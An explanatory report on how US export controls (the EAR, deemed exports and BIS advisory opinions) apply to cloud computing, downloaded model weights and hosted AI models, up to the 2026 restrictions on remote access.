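# Legal Control of Remote Services and Transferable Goods, from Cloud Computing to Hosted AI Models

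## Handing over a thing and providing a service: the basic terms

Export controls are government restrictions on what people may send to other countries. In the United States, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the main controls on goods, software and technical knowledge with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The regulations developed around deliveries, in which a machine crosses a border and a foreign buyer then has it.

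Cloud computing lets customers use a thing without taking delivery of it. A customer abroad can run a program, rent a processor or question an AI model without any of them leaving the supplier's building, so it is not obvious that the supplier has exported anything. *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), a client note from the law firm Latham & Watkins, traces the difficulty to a definition of "export" that predates the modern internet and was designed for physical shipments and equipment on the customer's premises. In 2026 the American government acted twice against remote use, with a June order barring foreign nationals from two of the AI company Anthropic's Claude models and a November rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies.

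### How an export licence works

Export licensing under the EAR starts with an item. BIS's *Definitions of Terms* limits items to commodities, software and technology, which excludes services. An American accountant who does a foreign client's books over the internet provides a service, but if the accountant sends the client a copy of the accounting program, that copy is an item. The EAR do restrict some conduct directly, such as an American's work in support of a foreign missile programme. But the law firm Baker McKenzie wrote in early 2026 that BIS "has not broadly regulated mere remote access" to an item's capabilities.

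The EAR cover every item in the United States and every item of American origin, wherever it is. They also cover some foreign-made items, such as those whose controlled American content exceeds a threshold, generally 25 per cent of the item's value. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* excludes most published software.

An item can be subject to the EAR and still need no licence. Under BIS's *General Prohibitions*, a person may go ahead unless the regulations affirmatively require permission. Whether they do depends on five facts listed in BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does.

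The exporter first finds the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit stands for one of ten categories and the letter for one of five groups. So 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, is equipment (A) in the electronics category (3), and 4E091, the entry for model weights, is technology (E) in the computer category (4). The entry also gives the reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. The exporter looks up those reasons and the destination in a table called the Country Chart. An X in the cell means the export needs a licence, unless a standing exception in the EAR covers it. Items without their own entry are classified as EAR99, and the exporter skips the chart for them.

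The remaining questions are about people, and they apply to EAR99 items too. The EAR forbid anyone to knowingly export an item to a prohibited end user or for a prohibited end use without a licence. BIS defines the end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the item. Because the definition includes receiving, somebody who only uses an item over a network fits it poorly. The question "What else do they do?" concerns dealings such as financing or freight forwarding in support of a weapons project.

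"Knowingly" has a wider meaning here than in ordinary speech. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, and BIS infers that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning the facts. If a buyer gives a Singapore address, pays from a bank in Shenzhen and will not say where the servers will be installed, a seller who decides not to ask further would have trouble claiming ignorance later.

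Three kinds of movement can need a licence:

- An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. Sending a server from California to Singapore is one, and so is emailing a controlled design file.
- A reexport is a shipment or transmission of the item from one foreign country to another, as when the Singapore buyer sends the server on to China.
- An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. The buyer makes one by reselling the server to a firm across town, and also by keeping it and turning it to a different purpose.

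Revealing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export, called a "deemed export", even though nothing crosses a border.

The exporter must determine whether a licence is needed and, if so, obtain it. Under BIS's *Basic guidance related to applying for a license*, only a person in the United States may apply to export, and the applicant is normally the party that has the power to determine and control the sending of the goods. A foreign company may apply to reexport. The application must give the names and addresses of all parties to the transaction, and BIS does not accept an application for goods already aboard the carrier. BIS's *Procedures for processing license applications* allows up to 90 days for a decision or a referral to the President.

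### What leaves the server

*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the American standards institute NIST, sorts cloud services by how much the customer controls. For export purposes, it helps to ask instead what leaves the provider's machines.

With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents processing power, storage or networking and runs software of its choice on it, including the operating system. The chips stay where they are, but the customer can take away the output of its programs, which can be very valuable. For example, a customer that rents enough AI chips for long enough can train a model on them and download it.

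With software as a service (SaaS), the customer uses the provider's application, through a web browser or through an interface for other programs, and controls at most a few settings. Results leave the server. The application does not. (Mell and Grance put a third form, platform as a service, between the two: the customer installs its own applications but leaves the operating system to the provider.)

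An application programming interface (API) is a fixed way for one program to send requests to another. In an API call to a hosted AI model, the customer's program sends a prompt, and the provider's servers run the model on it and send back only the answer. This is SaaS as Mell and Grance define it.

Model weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training. For practical purposes they are the model, because anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run, alter and copy it without contacting the developer. A customer who downloads the weights receives a copy of the model itself, and the supplier keeps the original.

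### One company, four transactions

A company in Singapore with a Chinese parent might (a) buy AI chips, (b) rent the same chips in a data centre, (c) download a model's weights, or (d) send prompts to the same model on its provider's servers. Only the manner of supply differs between (a) and (b), and between (c) and (d).

The company's address and ownership are deliberately in different countries. Rules based on where goods are delivered can treat such a company quite differently from rules based on who owns the customer. The November 2026 rule is based on ownership. It concerns data centres that serve companies with an ultimate parent headquartered in China, among other places, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

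| Transaction | What the company holds afterwards | Whether the supplier can stop the use later | What the supplier can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Buys AI chips | The chips | Not ordinarily; it can refuse further sales, repairs and updates | The order, the delivery address and the stated purpose; little after delivery |
| (b) Rents the same chips | The output of its own programs, perhaps including a trained model | Yes, by ending the rental | The account, the payments, how many chips ran and for how long; not necessarily what they computed |
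| (c) Downloads the weights | A full copy of the model | No | The download, and the customer's name if the supplier asks for one; nothing of the later use |
| (d) Sends prompts to the hosted model | The answers | Yes, by closing the account or withdrawing the model | The account, the payments, the network address, and the prompts and answers themselves |

A supplier cannot take back a chip or a weights file once the company has it. Unlike a chip, however, a weights file does not wear out, and the company can copy it at almost no cost and keep it in several places at once.

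The supplier in (b) sees less than the supplier in (d). Cloud systems meter the quantity of resources each customer uses, a feature that Mell and Grance call "measured service", and the provider can monitor, limit and report that use. The provider can tell from the meter that a thousand chips ran for a month, but it can only infer whether they trained a translation model or simulated a weapon, unless it also inspects the customer's programs. A model's provider has more direct access to the content, because the model has to process the prompt to answer it. How much the provider keeps, and whether any person or program reviews it, depends on its practices and contracts.

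Stopping a service also prevents only future use of it. If the data centre ends the rental after the company has downloaded its newly trained model, the company keeps the model. If the provider closes the API account, the company keeps the answers it has received, and a large enough collection of them can be used to train another model, a practice called distillation. So the rental in (b) can leave the company with something much like what it gets in (c), and the API access in (d) can give it part of what it needs to make something similar.

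The same use can involve both a transfer and a service. A company that has a model's weights but no chips may well rent computing power to run the model. Renting restores the power to cut off the use, but gives it to the data-centre operator rather than the model's developer, and the operator may not know which model is running.

### Checks at the border and checks during use

Traditional export controls suit the sale of chips best, because a physical shipment passes through a few known places where officials can stop it. Under BIS's *Export Clearance Requirements and Authorities*, the exporter of a controlled physical shipment usually files an electronic statement with the government, giving the parties, the classification, the value and the licence or other authority for the export. Officials can open and detain the goods, stop a carrier from loading them, and order a carrier that has already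 left to unload them or bring them back.

The United States has much less control over goods after delivery. The invoice for most listed goods must state that the buyer may not resell them elsewhere without American approval, and the law still forbids unlicensed reexport. But someone has to discover the breach in another country, and by then the chips may be running in a third. BIS can revoke a licence to prevent further shipments, but that does not affect goods already delivered.

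A download of weights is just as final as a sale of chips, but it passes through none of these checkpoints. Electronic exports are exempt from the filing, the invoice statement is required only for tangible goods, and there is no physical shipment to inspect or order back. BIS officers can seize intangible property that is liable to forfeiture, but seizing one copy of a file does not affect the other copies. Of the four transactions, this is the one where control depends almost entirely on the decision made before the transfer.

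A service supplier can keep reassessing its customer. If it misjudged the Singapore company in January, it can discover the mistake in March, when usage does not match the stated business, and close the account the same day. A chip seller that discovers the same mistake after delivery cannot cut off the company's use of the chips.

By contrast, a service has no single moment at which an official could review it. Mell and Grance define cloud computing partly by the customer's ability to obtain capacity without human contact at the provider. A customer can open an account and start work within minutes, and a large provider answers millions of API calls, so a review of up to 90 days for each would be impractical.

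Identifying who is using the service is probably a harder problem than the number of calls. For goods, BIS lets one application cover a reasonable estimate of all the shipments to be made while the licence is valid, and a control on a service could likewise apply to the customer instead of to each prompt. But a licence application has to name every party, whereas an account may name only the person who opened it. The Singapore company might sign up openly, buy access from a reseller, or have an employee register with a private card and route the traffic through Japan.

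The place of use is also uncertain in a rental. A crate of chips has a definite destination, but rented chips may be in Malaysia while the engineers using them are in Singapore and the parent company uses the results in Beijing. Latham & Watkins suggest that cloud companies consider screening by location and IP address, managing identities and access, and keeping audit logs. With these tools, a provider can see which login connected and from what address, but cannot establish from them alone who used the login or who owns that person's employer.

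## When showing technology to a foreigner counts as exporting it

The lack of a shipment does not by itself put the use of a hosted model outside export law. An engineer in the United States who explains a controlled manufacturing process to a foreign colleague may be making a deemed export.

The Export Control Act of 1949 already covered "technical data." In 1976 a Defense Department task force under J. Fred Bucy, an executive at Texas Instruments, argued that the government should worry less about finished products and more about design and manufacturing know-how. A foreign factory that learns how to build machine tools no longer needs to import them. If the control applied only at the border, a foreign engineer could learn the process in Ohio and fly home without carrying anything customs officers could seize.

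### The rule, step by step

The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code. BIS defines technology as information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. It can be a blueprint, a formula, a manual, a conversation or something a visitor learns by looking. Many control-list entries cover only some of these activities. Where an entry controls "use" technology, BIS requires the information to cover all six activities from operation to refurbishing, so instructions that only teach someone to operate a machine do not qualify.

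The next element is a "release". Section 734.15 of the EAR recognises two kinds. One is an inspection, visual or otherwise, that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person. The other is an oral or written exchange of technology or source code with a foreign person. (The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also listed the use abroad of personal knowledge acquired in the United States. BIS dropped that entry in 2016 because the other two already covered it.)

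Under section 734.13, releasing technology to a foreign person inside the United States is an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The release needs a licence only if sending the same technology to that country would need one. Birthplace does not matter, so showing a drawing to a woman who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen is an export to Canada, and most technology can go to Canada without a licence. Employers told BIS in 2015 that they struggled to establish whether someone had permanent residency in a foreign country. BIS agreed the complaint had merit but postponed dealing with it because it was too complex for the rule BIS was then writing.

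American citizens, lawful permanent residents and certain protected individuals, such as refugees, are not "foreign persons". A Chinese citizen with a green card can therefore read the same drawing as an American colleague. BIS gives no reason for this in its definition, but it takes the protected group from a section of immigration law that forbids employers to discriminate by citizenship status. Without the exemption, employers would often risk breaking one law by obeying the other. The exemption also fits the idea behind the rule, that a foreign employee may take the knowledge home, because a permanent resident has made a home in the United States. It does not cover what these people send abroad, so if the green-card holder emails the drawing to Shanghai, that is an ordinary export.

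A similar rule applies abroad. If the Singapore company lawfully holds American technology and shows it to an Indian engineer in its Singapore office, that is a "deemed reexport" to India unless one of several exclusions applies. The simplest exclusion covers a company that is allowed to have the technology and knows that the engineer's country could receive it without an individual licence. Another lets the company show the technology to a regular employee if, among other conditions, it has screened that person for substantive contacts with countries under an American arms embargo.

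### Source code and object code

Programmers write source code, which a compiler turns into object code, the form that a computer executes. Section 734.13 covers the release of source code "but not object code". Someone who reads source code can learn how the program works and write a similar one, while someone who runs the compiled program learns mainly what it does.

The line is not watertight, because a skilled person can work backwards from object code. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a *Harvard Law Review* blog essay of June 2026, calls that process challenging and inefficient, and draws attention to the fact that the EAR exclude object code from deemed exports anyway. (Fable is one of the two Claude models in that month's order.)

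The exclusion applies only to deemed exports. Source code and compiled software are both items, so sending a compiled program out of the country is still an export.

Encryption software has a separate definition of "export", in section 734.17. It covers shipments abroad and transfers to a foreign embassy or affiliate in the United States, but it does not mention showing code to an individual foreigner there. Under that wording, letting a foreign colleague read encryption source code is not a deemed export, although the general rule still covers other encryption technology. In another respect, the definition is much broader than the general one. A person who makes controlled encryption software available for download from abroad has exported it, even if nobody downloads it, unless that person takes adequate precautions against unauthorised transfers. BIS has therefore been willing to treat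 availability alone as an export, but it did so expressly and for one class of software.

### Brief viewing and potential access

For everything else, BIS took the opposite approach in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). The older rules referred to foreigners visually inspecting American equipment and facilities, which left companies unsure whether a factory tour was an export. BIS changed the wording to require that an inspection reveal technology or source code, and explained in the preamble that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily enough. A visitor who walks past a machine does not usually learn how to build one.

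The preamble also says that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release, because such access by definition reveals nothing. If an employee has permission to open a folder of controlled drawings but never opens it, the company has not exported the drawings. The State Department, which runs the separate controls on military items, previously treated theoretical access alone as an export. It dropped that view in the same reform, according to *Commerce and State Departments Revise Technology Export Definitions*, by the law firm Hughes Hubbard.

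Some commenters wanted BIS to add "actually" before "reveals" in the regulation. BIS declined because it thought the meaning was clear enough. As a result, the requirement to reveal something is in the regulation, but the sentence about potential access is only in the preamble. This difference is relevant to whether an answer to a prompt "releases" a hosted model.

Under section 734.15, anyone who causes a release by using a password or decryption key needs the same authorisation as for an export. In BIS's example of a hacked database, the hacker has caused the release, and the company that stored the technology there has not. The hacker is liable even without knowing that the files were controlled, but someone who merely hands over a password is liable only if they know that the result will be an unlicensed release.

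A provision from December 2024 comes closer to controlling use. A software licence key that lets a customer run a controlled program, or renews the right to run it, needs the same export licence as the program itself, even if the key reveals nothing about how the program works. But the customer ordinarily already has the program or the hardware, and the EAR classify the key together with that item.

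### A foreign engineer in an American laboratory

Suppose a laboratory in Texas employs a Chinese citizen on a work visa. The laboratory owns an unpublished simulation program unrelated to encryption, and it would need a licence to export either the source code or the compiled version to China.

| What the engineer does | Deemed export? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the source code on a colleague's screen | Yes, to China | The inspection reveals source code |
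| Listens while a colleague explains the key routines at a whiteboard | Yes, if the explanation contains controlled technology or source code | An oral exchange is a release |
| Has permission to open the source-code folder but never opens it | No | Potential access reveals nothing |
| Opens the folder with a borrowed password and reads the code | Yes | The engineer has caused a release; the colleague is liable too if the colleague knew this would happen |
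| Runs the compiled program on a laboratory computer | No | The rule leaves out object code |
| Sends inputs to the program through a terminal and reads the results | No, unless the results are themselves controlled technology | The results do not reveal the source code |
| Copies the compiled program to a laptop and flies to Shanghai with it | No, but it is an ordinary export | The software has left the United States |

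University compliance offices give similar advice about equipment. The University of Pittsburgh's *Export (EAR 734.2(b)(1) and ITAR 120.17)* tells researchers that a foreign person in the United States may operate an item controlled under the EAR without an export licence, but access to the technology behind it may require one.

The terminal case is closest to a hosted service, and the qualification in the table can matter a good deal here. If the program only reports that a design would fail under load, the engineer learns a fact about the design. If it produces complete manufacturing instructions for a controlled turbine blade, those instructions may be technology in their own right, and the engineer has read them. Neither output reveals the simulation program itself. To apply the rule, the laboratory has to know both what the program's output contains and how the program is classified.

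If the engineer obtained a green card, none of these acts would be a deemed export, though the flight to Shanghai would still be an export. If the engineer used the terminal from Shanghai, the rule on releases inside the United States would not apply, and the question would be whether anything had left the country. A January 2009 BIS opinion on grid and cloud computing services addressed remote users of computing power, and a January 2011 opinion addressed the foreign staff who run a cloud provider's systems.

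### Published code and the encryption cases

The laboratory could also avoid the problem by publishing the source code. Under section 734.7, technology and software are generally outside the EAR once somebody has made them available to the public "without restrictions upon [their] further dissemination". This can be done through a library, an open conference, a subscription that anyone may buy or a public website. Submitting a manuscript to a journal with the intention of publishing it also qualifies. Anyone, including the engineer and people in China, could then read the code freely.

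Publishing technology to the whole world does not need a licence, even though disclosing it to one foreign colleague can require one. A licence can hardly keep information from one government when everyone else has it, and a general duty to ask permission before publishing would raise constitutional free-speech problems. One commenter on the 2016 rule called internet posting a loophole because the website might be obscure and the rule sets no minimum posting time. BIS kept the exclusion for published material. It also acknowledged that the definition does not address material posted by someone other than its rightful owner, and left such cases to other laws.

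A related exclusion covers the results of fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics, if such results are ordinarily published and the researchers are free to publish them. It does not cover everything that goes into the research. If a company lends a university a proprietary design for an otherwise open project, showing the design to a foreign student can still be a deemed export.

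Published encryption software remains subject to the EAR unless it meets further conditions, an exception that dates from a dispute in the 1990s. The State Department originally controlled most such software as a munition. An executive order of November 1996 led to its transfer to the Commerce Department's list (Code of Federal Regulations, 2001). The order justified the control by what encryption software can do, rather than by the information it conveys. Two academics argued in court that this distinction did not work for source code, which programmers also read.

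Daniel Bernstein, then a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and in 1995 he sued the government over its licensing scheme. A federal trial judge held that source code is speech. In May 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that the scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get government permission before speaking. The court then withdrew that opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place because the government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, so Bernstein's victory on appeal never became binding precedent.

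Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed book chapter containing such code without a licence, but would need one for the electronic version. He sued and lost in the trial court. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio and neighbouring states, reversed and held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also accepted that the government may regulate code for what it does, and that national security can outweigh the interest in speech. The export rules had changed by then, so the judges returned the case to the trial court to consider the new rules, without deciding whether the old ones had been valid.

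Under the surviving appellate ruling, source code can be both protected speech and a controlled item, but the ruling does not settle how much licensing the Constitution permits. The EAR still treat paper and electronic copies differently. A printed book of encryption source code is not subject to the regulations, while the same code on a disk is, unless it qualifies as publicly available. Both plaintiffs wanted to give people code to read, so the rulings offer little guidance on a program that foreigners can use without seeing its code.

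### Enforcement

BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in fiscal year 2025, taking 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for that year. The total combines deemed exports with ordinary shipments, so it does not measure how often employers seek permission to share technology with foreign staff.

The penalty figures likewise provide little information about conversations in laboratories. In fiscal year 2025 BIS completed 53 administrative enforcement actions and imposed about $108 million in civil penalties. Of that, $95 million came from one case against Cadence Design Systems, which had exported chip-design software and hardware to Chinese parties on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties subject to special licence requirements.

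When BIS does penalise the transfer of knowledge, the evidence is often a file that somebody sent or uploaded. In *$2.78 Million Penalty for Illegal Aerospace and Military Exports*, the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes a company that emailed controlled technology to a subsidiary's office in Guangzhou and kept copies of employees' emails on a server in Germany. It had also shipped controlled metal powder to China. In *Penalties Issued for Export Violations*, the same firm reports a fine of nearly $375,000 for uploading the specifications of a controlled item. Neither is clearly a deemed-export case. An explanation at a whiteboard may not leave the record that an email does of what was shared, with whom and when. Inspections abroad are no substitute for that record. Of the 1,840 end-use checks that BIS completed in fiscal year 2025, 1,786 took place after a shipment, when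 an official can look for the goods but cannot check what an engineer remembers.

The government's main China controls on advanced chips, issued in October 2022, restricted the technology and source code for advanced computing and chipmaking but did not require deemed-export licences. Companies in the United States could therefore release both to Chinese nationals there without a licence. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024), BIS and the other agencies judged that the benefits of foreign talent outweighed the risk that employees would unlawfully pass the technology to China. Most public commenters agreed, warning that licences would hamper recruitment and force companies to remove experienced staff.

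Sending the technology to China remained illegal without a licence, and BIS relied partly on companies' own controls to prevent it. Its officials argued that companies had good reason to be careful, since a leak could ruin them as well as lead to prosecution. The Inspector General did not dispute the decision to exempt deemed exports, and in a sample of 76 approved applications for exports to China, auditors found none that BIS had approved against the rules. But the Inspector General objected that BIS had no programme for assessing whether companies' internal controls worked, and recommended that it take active steps against unauthorised releases, such as a mitigation plan. BIS agreed in August 2024 and said it would do more outreach to the companies concerned.

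## Why cloud computing was ruled not to be an export, 2009 to 2020

The deemed-export rule applies to foreigners inside the United States. A customer in Singapore who runs a program on a server in Virginia is outside the country and may never see any source code. BIS addressed this kind of use in three advisory opinions, letters explaining how the agency interprets its rules on facts a requester has described. It issued them in January 2009, January 2011 and November 2014, and each favoured the cloud provider.

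### The 2009 opinion

In October 2008 a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) five questions about selling computing capacity over the internet. Its customers stored data or ran predetermined programs on their own data, and the company said a provider could not see which application a customer was running. BIS answered on 13 January 2009 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009).

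BIS concluded that the EAR do not cover the service, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." This conclusion applies only to the computing capacity. If the provider sends the customer a connection program that is not publicly available, it has exported software. Unpublished manuals and consulting on how to use the system are also subject to the EAR.

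The company also asked who is responsible for exporting what customers produce on its computers. Suppose a customer abroad uses rented computers to design a controlled turbine blade and then downloads the design, so that an item does leave the United States. Under the EAR, the exporter must be in the United States and must have the power of a "principal party in interest" to decide whether the item goes abroad. A principal party in interest is one that receives the primary benefit of the transaction, "monetary or otherwise." BIS reasoned that the customer is the principal party because it benefits most from exporting the design. The provider is therefore not the exporter, unless it acts as the customer's agent for the export.

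Lawyers usually summarise this as a rule that the customer is responsible, which is right for American customers but not for foreign ones. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) summarised it that way. In August 2011 Nixon Peabody, another law firm, gave the example of an American company that puts controlled data on an American provider's cloud, from which somebody in India downloads it. The firm expected the government to hold the American company accountable. When asked about foreign users, however, BIS wrote that such a user "cannot be the exporter", because the definition covers only people in the United States. For the turbine blade, BIS therefore ruled out both the customer and the provider as exporter and named nobody else.

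BIS told the company that, because its service was outside the EAR, it did not have to ask about customers' nationality. The company still had to follow a separate rule on Americans' support for missile, chemical and biological weapons programmes, which covers services as well as goods. That rule applies only if the provider knows that its service will directly assist such work, and a provider that cannot see the software its customers run will rarely know. BIS also warned that the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, might require a licence to serve certain places or people.

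### An older limit on remote use

The company's remaining question was about a rule that did restrict remote use. License Exception APP (short for "adjusted peak performance", a measure of a computer's speed) is a standing permission to export certain powerful computers without an individual licence. The 2006 text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *15 C.F.R. § 740.7 Computers (APP)*, applied on the condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria could not use the computers "either physically or computationally." Certain commercial buyers only had to deny those nationals the ability to program the machine. A rule in the Federal Register (2002) had already applied a similar ban to computers sent abroad for chemical weapons inspections.

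BIS imposed more detailed conditions on powerful computers that did need an individual licence. The standard terms, given in *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, a BIS web page archived in 2008, prohibited remote computational access without the agency's permission. The buyer had to control passwords, keep usage logs for at least two years and let American officials inspect the logs and programs. Most commercial buyers only had to sign a certification, but BIS and other agencies could demand more in riskier cases.

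The plan defined computational access as "the ability to create, load, or execute a program." It excluded retrieving stored data and sending transactions to an approved program, as a bank's customers do. This is close to the modern distinction between renting infrastructure and using someone else's software. A customer who rents chips and loads a training program would have computational access. Someone who only sends prompts to a hosted model looks more like the bank's customer, although the drafters had much simpler programs in mind.

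In the 2009 opinion, BIS said that the APP condition stayed with an exported computer even if the buyer used it to provide a service that was itself outside the EAR. But it concluded that the condition did not apply to a cloud whose provider could not tell which machine a user was reaching. BIS reasoned that the condition was meant for individual systems, while a cloud spreads work over many machines, some of which were not exported under License Exception APP. The requester had suggested much the same argument in an email two months earlier. The argument is a practical one, and a provider that rents out identifiable machines could not rely on it.

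BIS deleted the entire condition in June 2010. *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations Based Upon a Systematic Review* (2010) explained that the text referred to a supplement that no longer existed, and that restricting physical access to computer rooms was no longer necessary "in a distributed computing environment." It gave no separate reason for dropping the limit on computational access. The ban on releasing the related technology and source code to the listed nationals remained in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012).

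In August 2026 the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* still required a safeguard plan with any application to send a high-performance computer to certain destinations, including Iran and North Korea. So the United States had regulated remote use before cloud computing became common, but it did so through conditions on computers it had allowed to leave the country. Those conditions did not cover a foreigner who logged in to a computer in Virginia.

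### The provider's foreign staff

The January 2011 opinion concerned cloud providers' employees. A provider in the United States may employ foreign network administrators, and customers may store controlled drawings on its servers. BIS had to decide whether the provider makes a deemed export when such an administrator sees a customer's drawings.

BIS concluded that a provider of computing capacity "would not be making a 'deemed export'" if a foreign administrator monitored or screened the customer's technology, because it had found in 2009 that such a provider is not an exporter.

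Clif Burns criticised this within a month, in Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011). He wrote that the rule uses the word "deemed" because somebody who gives a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States is not an exporter in the ordinary sense. The objection is strong, because BIS had defined the exporter in 2009 by control over sending items out of the country, and nothing leaves the country in a deemed export. By BIS's reasoning, a laboratory that shows a controlled drawing to a foreign engineer might also escape the rule.

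Nixon Peabody shared the doubt. If neither the provider nor its administrator is responsible, the responsibility falls on the customer. The firm advised customers to sign contracts requiring providers to keep foreign administrators away from controlled data, but warned that no contract would shift the legal responsibility to the provider. Many customers could not find out where their data was. Burns added that administrators of ordinary internet servers can also intercept unprotected data passing through them, so the problem extended beyond cloud companies.

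The definitions BIS adopted in 2016 reduced the difficulty but did not resolve it. Since potential access is not a release, a customer does not export drawings merely by storing them where a foreign administrator could see them. If the administrator does open them, the 2016 rule on causing a release seems to make the administrator responsible first. This is easier to reconcile with the deemed-export rule than the reasoning in the 2011 opinion, which BIS did not withdraw.

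### Software that the customer never downloads

In September 2014 a requester asked about "cloud-based storefronts", a form of software as a service in which customers use an application on the provider's server instead of downloading it. The software included encryption products that BIS treated as sensitive enough to restrict their export to many foreign governments. The question was whether a government agency from a country not on a favoured list would need a licence to use these products online.

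BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concluded that "there is no export of software" when a foreign user runs a program on an American server. The user sends data to the server and receives the results, but the program stays where it is. Without an export, there is nothing to license. BIS also said that a company could use a licence exception to send such software to a non-government host abroad, in any country except Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. If government agencies then used it there through the cloud, no reexport would take place.

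A foreign ministry could therefore use every function of an encryption program, even though the supplier needed a licence to send it the program. In Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)*, Burns called this view of software exports "literalist". He observed that a foreigner who edits a picture with Photoshop on an American server uses the program just as if it were installed at home, apart from a possible delay.

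Offering an encryption program for download abroad can be an export, but under BIS's reading, offering the same program for remote use abroad is not. One rationale for this reading is that a user without a copy cannot study the program, pass it on or keep running it after the account closes. That rationale is weaker than usual for encryption, because the government controlled such software for what it can do, and a ministry that uses it remotely can do the same things with it.

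BIS wrote that "there may be export of technology in this context" but did not say when. One possibility, suggested by the laboratory terminal in Texas, is that a program might return results that are themselves controlled technology. The opinion also did not mention OFAC. Burns pointed out that an American company that lets a user in Iran run its software may break sanctions law without exporting any software.

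### Encrypted data and its keys

The three opinions mainly protected providers. Their customers' own files could still be exported without their knowledge. A cloud company might route an American manufacturer's drawings through the Netherlands and store them in Singapore. If the drawings were controlled, each transfer was potentially an export, and the manufacturer might not know it had happened.

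BIS dealt with this in its 2016 revision of definitions by excluding properly encrypted data from the meaning of "export". Storing a file on a foreign server discloses nothing if nobody abroad can read it. The exclusion, in section 734.18 of the EAR, took effect on 1 September 2016. The State Department created a similar exclusion for technical data about military items in its *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2019), known as ITAR. That exclusion took effect on 25 March 2020, according to the law firm Thompson Hine.

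The table compares the current conditions in BIS's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers* with those in *§ 120.54 Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

| Condition | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Type of data | Unclassified technology or software | Unclassified technical data |
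| Encryption | End to end, with no means of decryption given to a third party | The same |
| Strength | The federal standard FIPS 140-2 or its successors, or a method at least as effective | The same federal standard, or a method comparable to at least 128-bit AES, a common cipher |
| Location | No intentional storage in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo | No intentional storage in a prohibited country, and no sending to a person there or from there |
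| Recipient | No separate condition | The sender, an American person in the United States, or somebody with authorisation |

"End to end" means the data stays encrypted between the sender and the intended recipient. BIS first proposed that nobody could decrypt it anywhere in between. Companies objected that their own systems routinely decrypt and re-encrypt messages, so BIS allowed this within a company's "security boundary", which also lets the company scan for viruses. But the boundary cannot extend across countries, so the data must be encrypted before it crosses any border. BIS also accepted that a sender cannot control every route through the internet, so data merely passing through an embargoed country does not count as stored there.

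Under the exclusion, sending an encrypted file is not an export, so a company could send one to Shanghai through a permitted server and then supply the key separately. To address this risk, Section 734.19 requires authorisation to hand over a key or password if sending the data itself would require it and the person handing it over knows that an unauthorised release will result. For example, a manufacturer may keep encrypted turbine drawings on a server in Ireland without exporting them. But if it emails the key to an engineer in Shanghai so that the engineer can open them, it needs the same authorisation as it would to email the drawings.

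BIS originally planned to include the transfer of keys in the definition of "export". Commenters feared that keys would themselves become controlled items, which would disrupt ordinary systems for storing and managing them. Under the final rule, the treatment of a key depends on what it unlocks. The State Department similarly covered keys in its definition of "release", according to a summary on Mondaq.

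The exclusion is convenient for storage. Latham & Watkins give the example of a company that backs up its emails on a foreign server. The company may not need a licence, or even need to check whether the emails contain controlled technology, until it gives somebody abroad the means to read them. The exclusion is much less useful for processing, because an online application usually has to decrypt a customer's drawings to work on them, and if the provider holds the key, a third party has the means of decryption.

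### How much the opinions settle

BIS wrote the opinions for particular requesters, and in 2009 it warned that any deviation from the facts it had been given might lead to different obligations. It also spoke only for itself. According to Nixon Peabody, neither the State Department nor OFAC had taken a formal position on cloud computing as of 2011.

The regulations have never explicitly stated that providing computing capacity is not an export. Section 734.18 lists activities that are not exports, including launching a spacecraft and sending encrypted data, but providing computing capacity is not on the list. The cloud industry therefore depends on the general definition of "export" and on BIS's letters about it. An agency can change its guidance more easily than a regulation, as commenters noted in the 2016 rulemaking, when BIS moved a set of questions and answers from the EAR to its website.

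The industry was aware of this weakness. In December 2023, when BIS was considering limits on remote access to advanced AI chips, BSA (2023), a trade association for business-software companies, asked it to reaffirm all three opinions, which BSA called "legal precedents." BSA conceded that controls might be justified where military users or companies on the Entity List used such chips for military purposes, but it opposed a ban on whole countries, arguing that customers would turn to Chinese cloud providers. All three opinions were still listed on BIS's *Advisory Opinions* page in May 2026.

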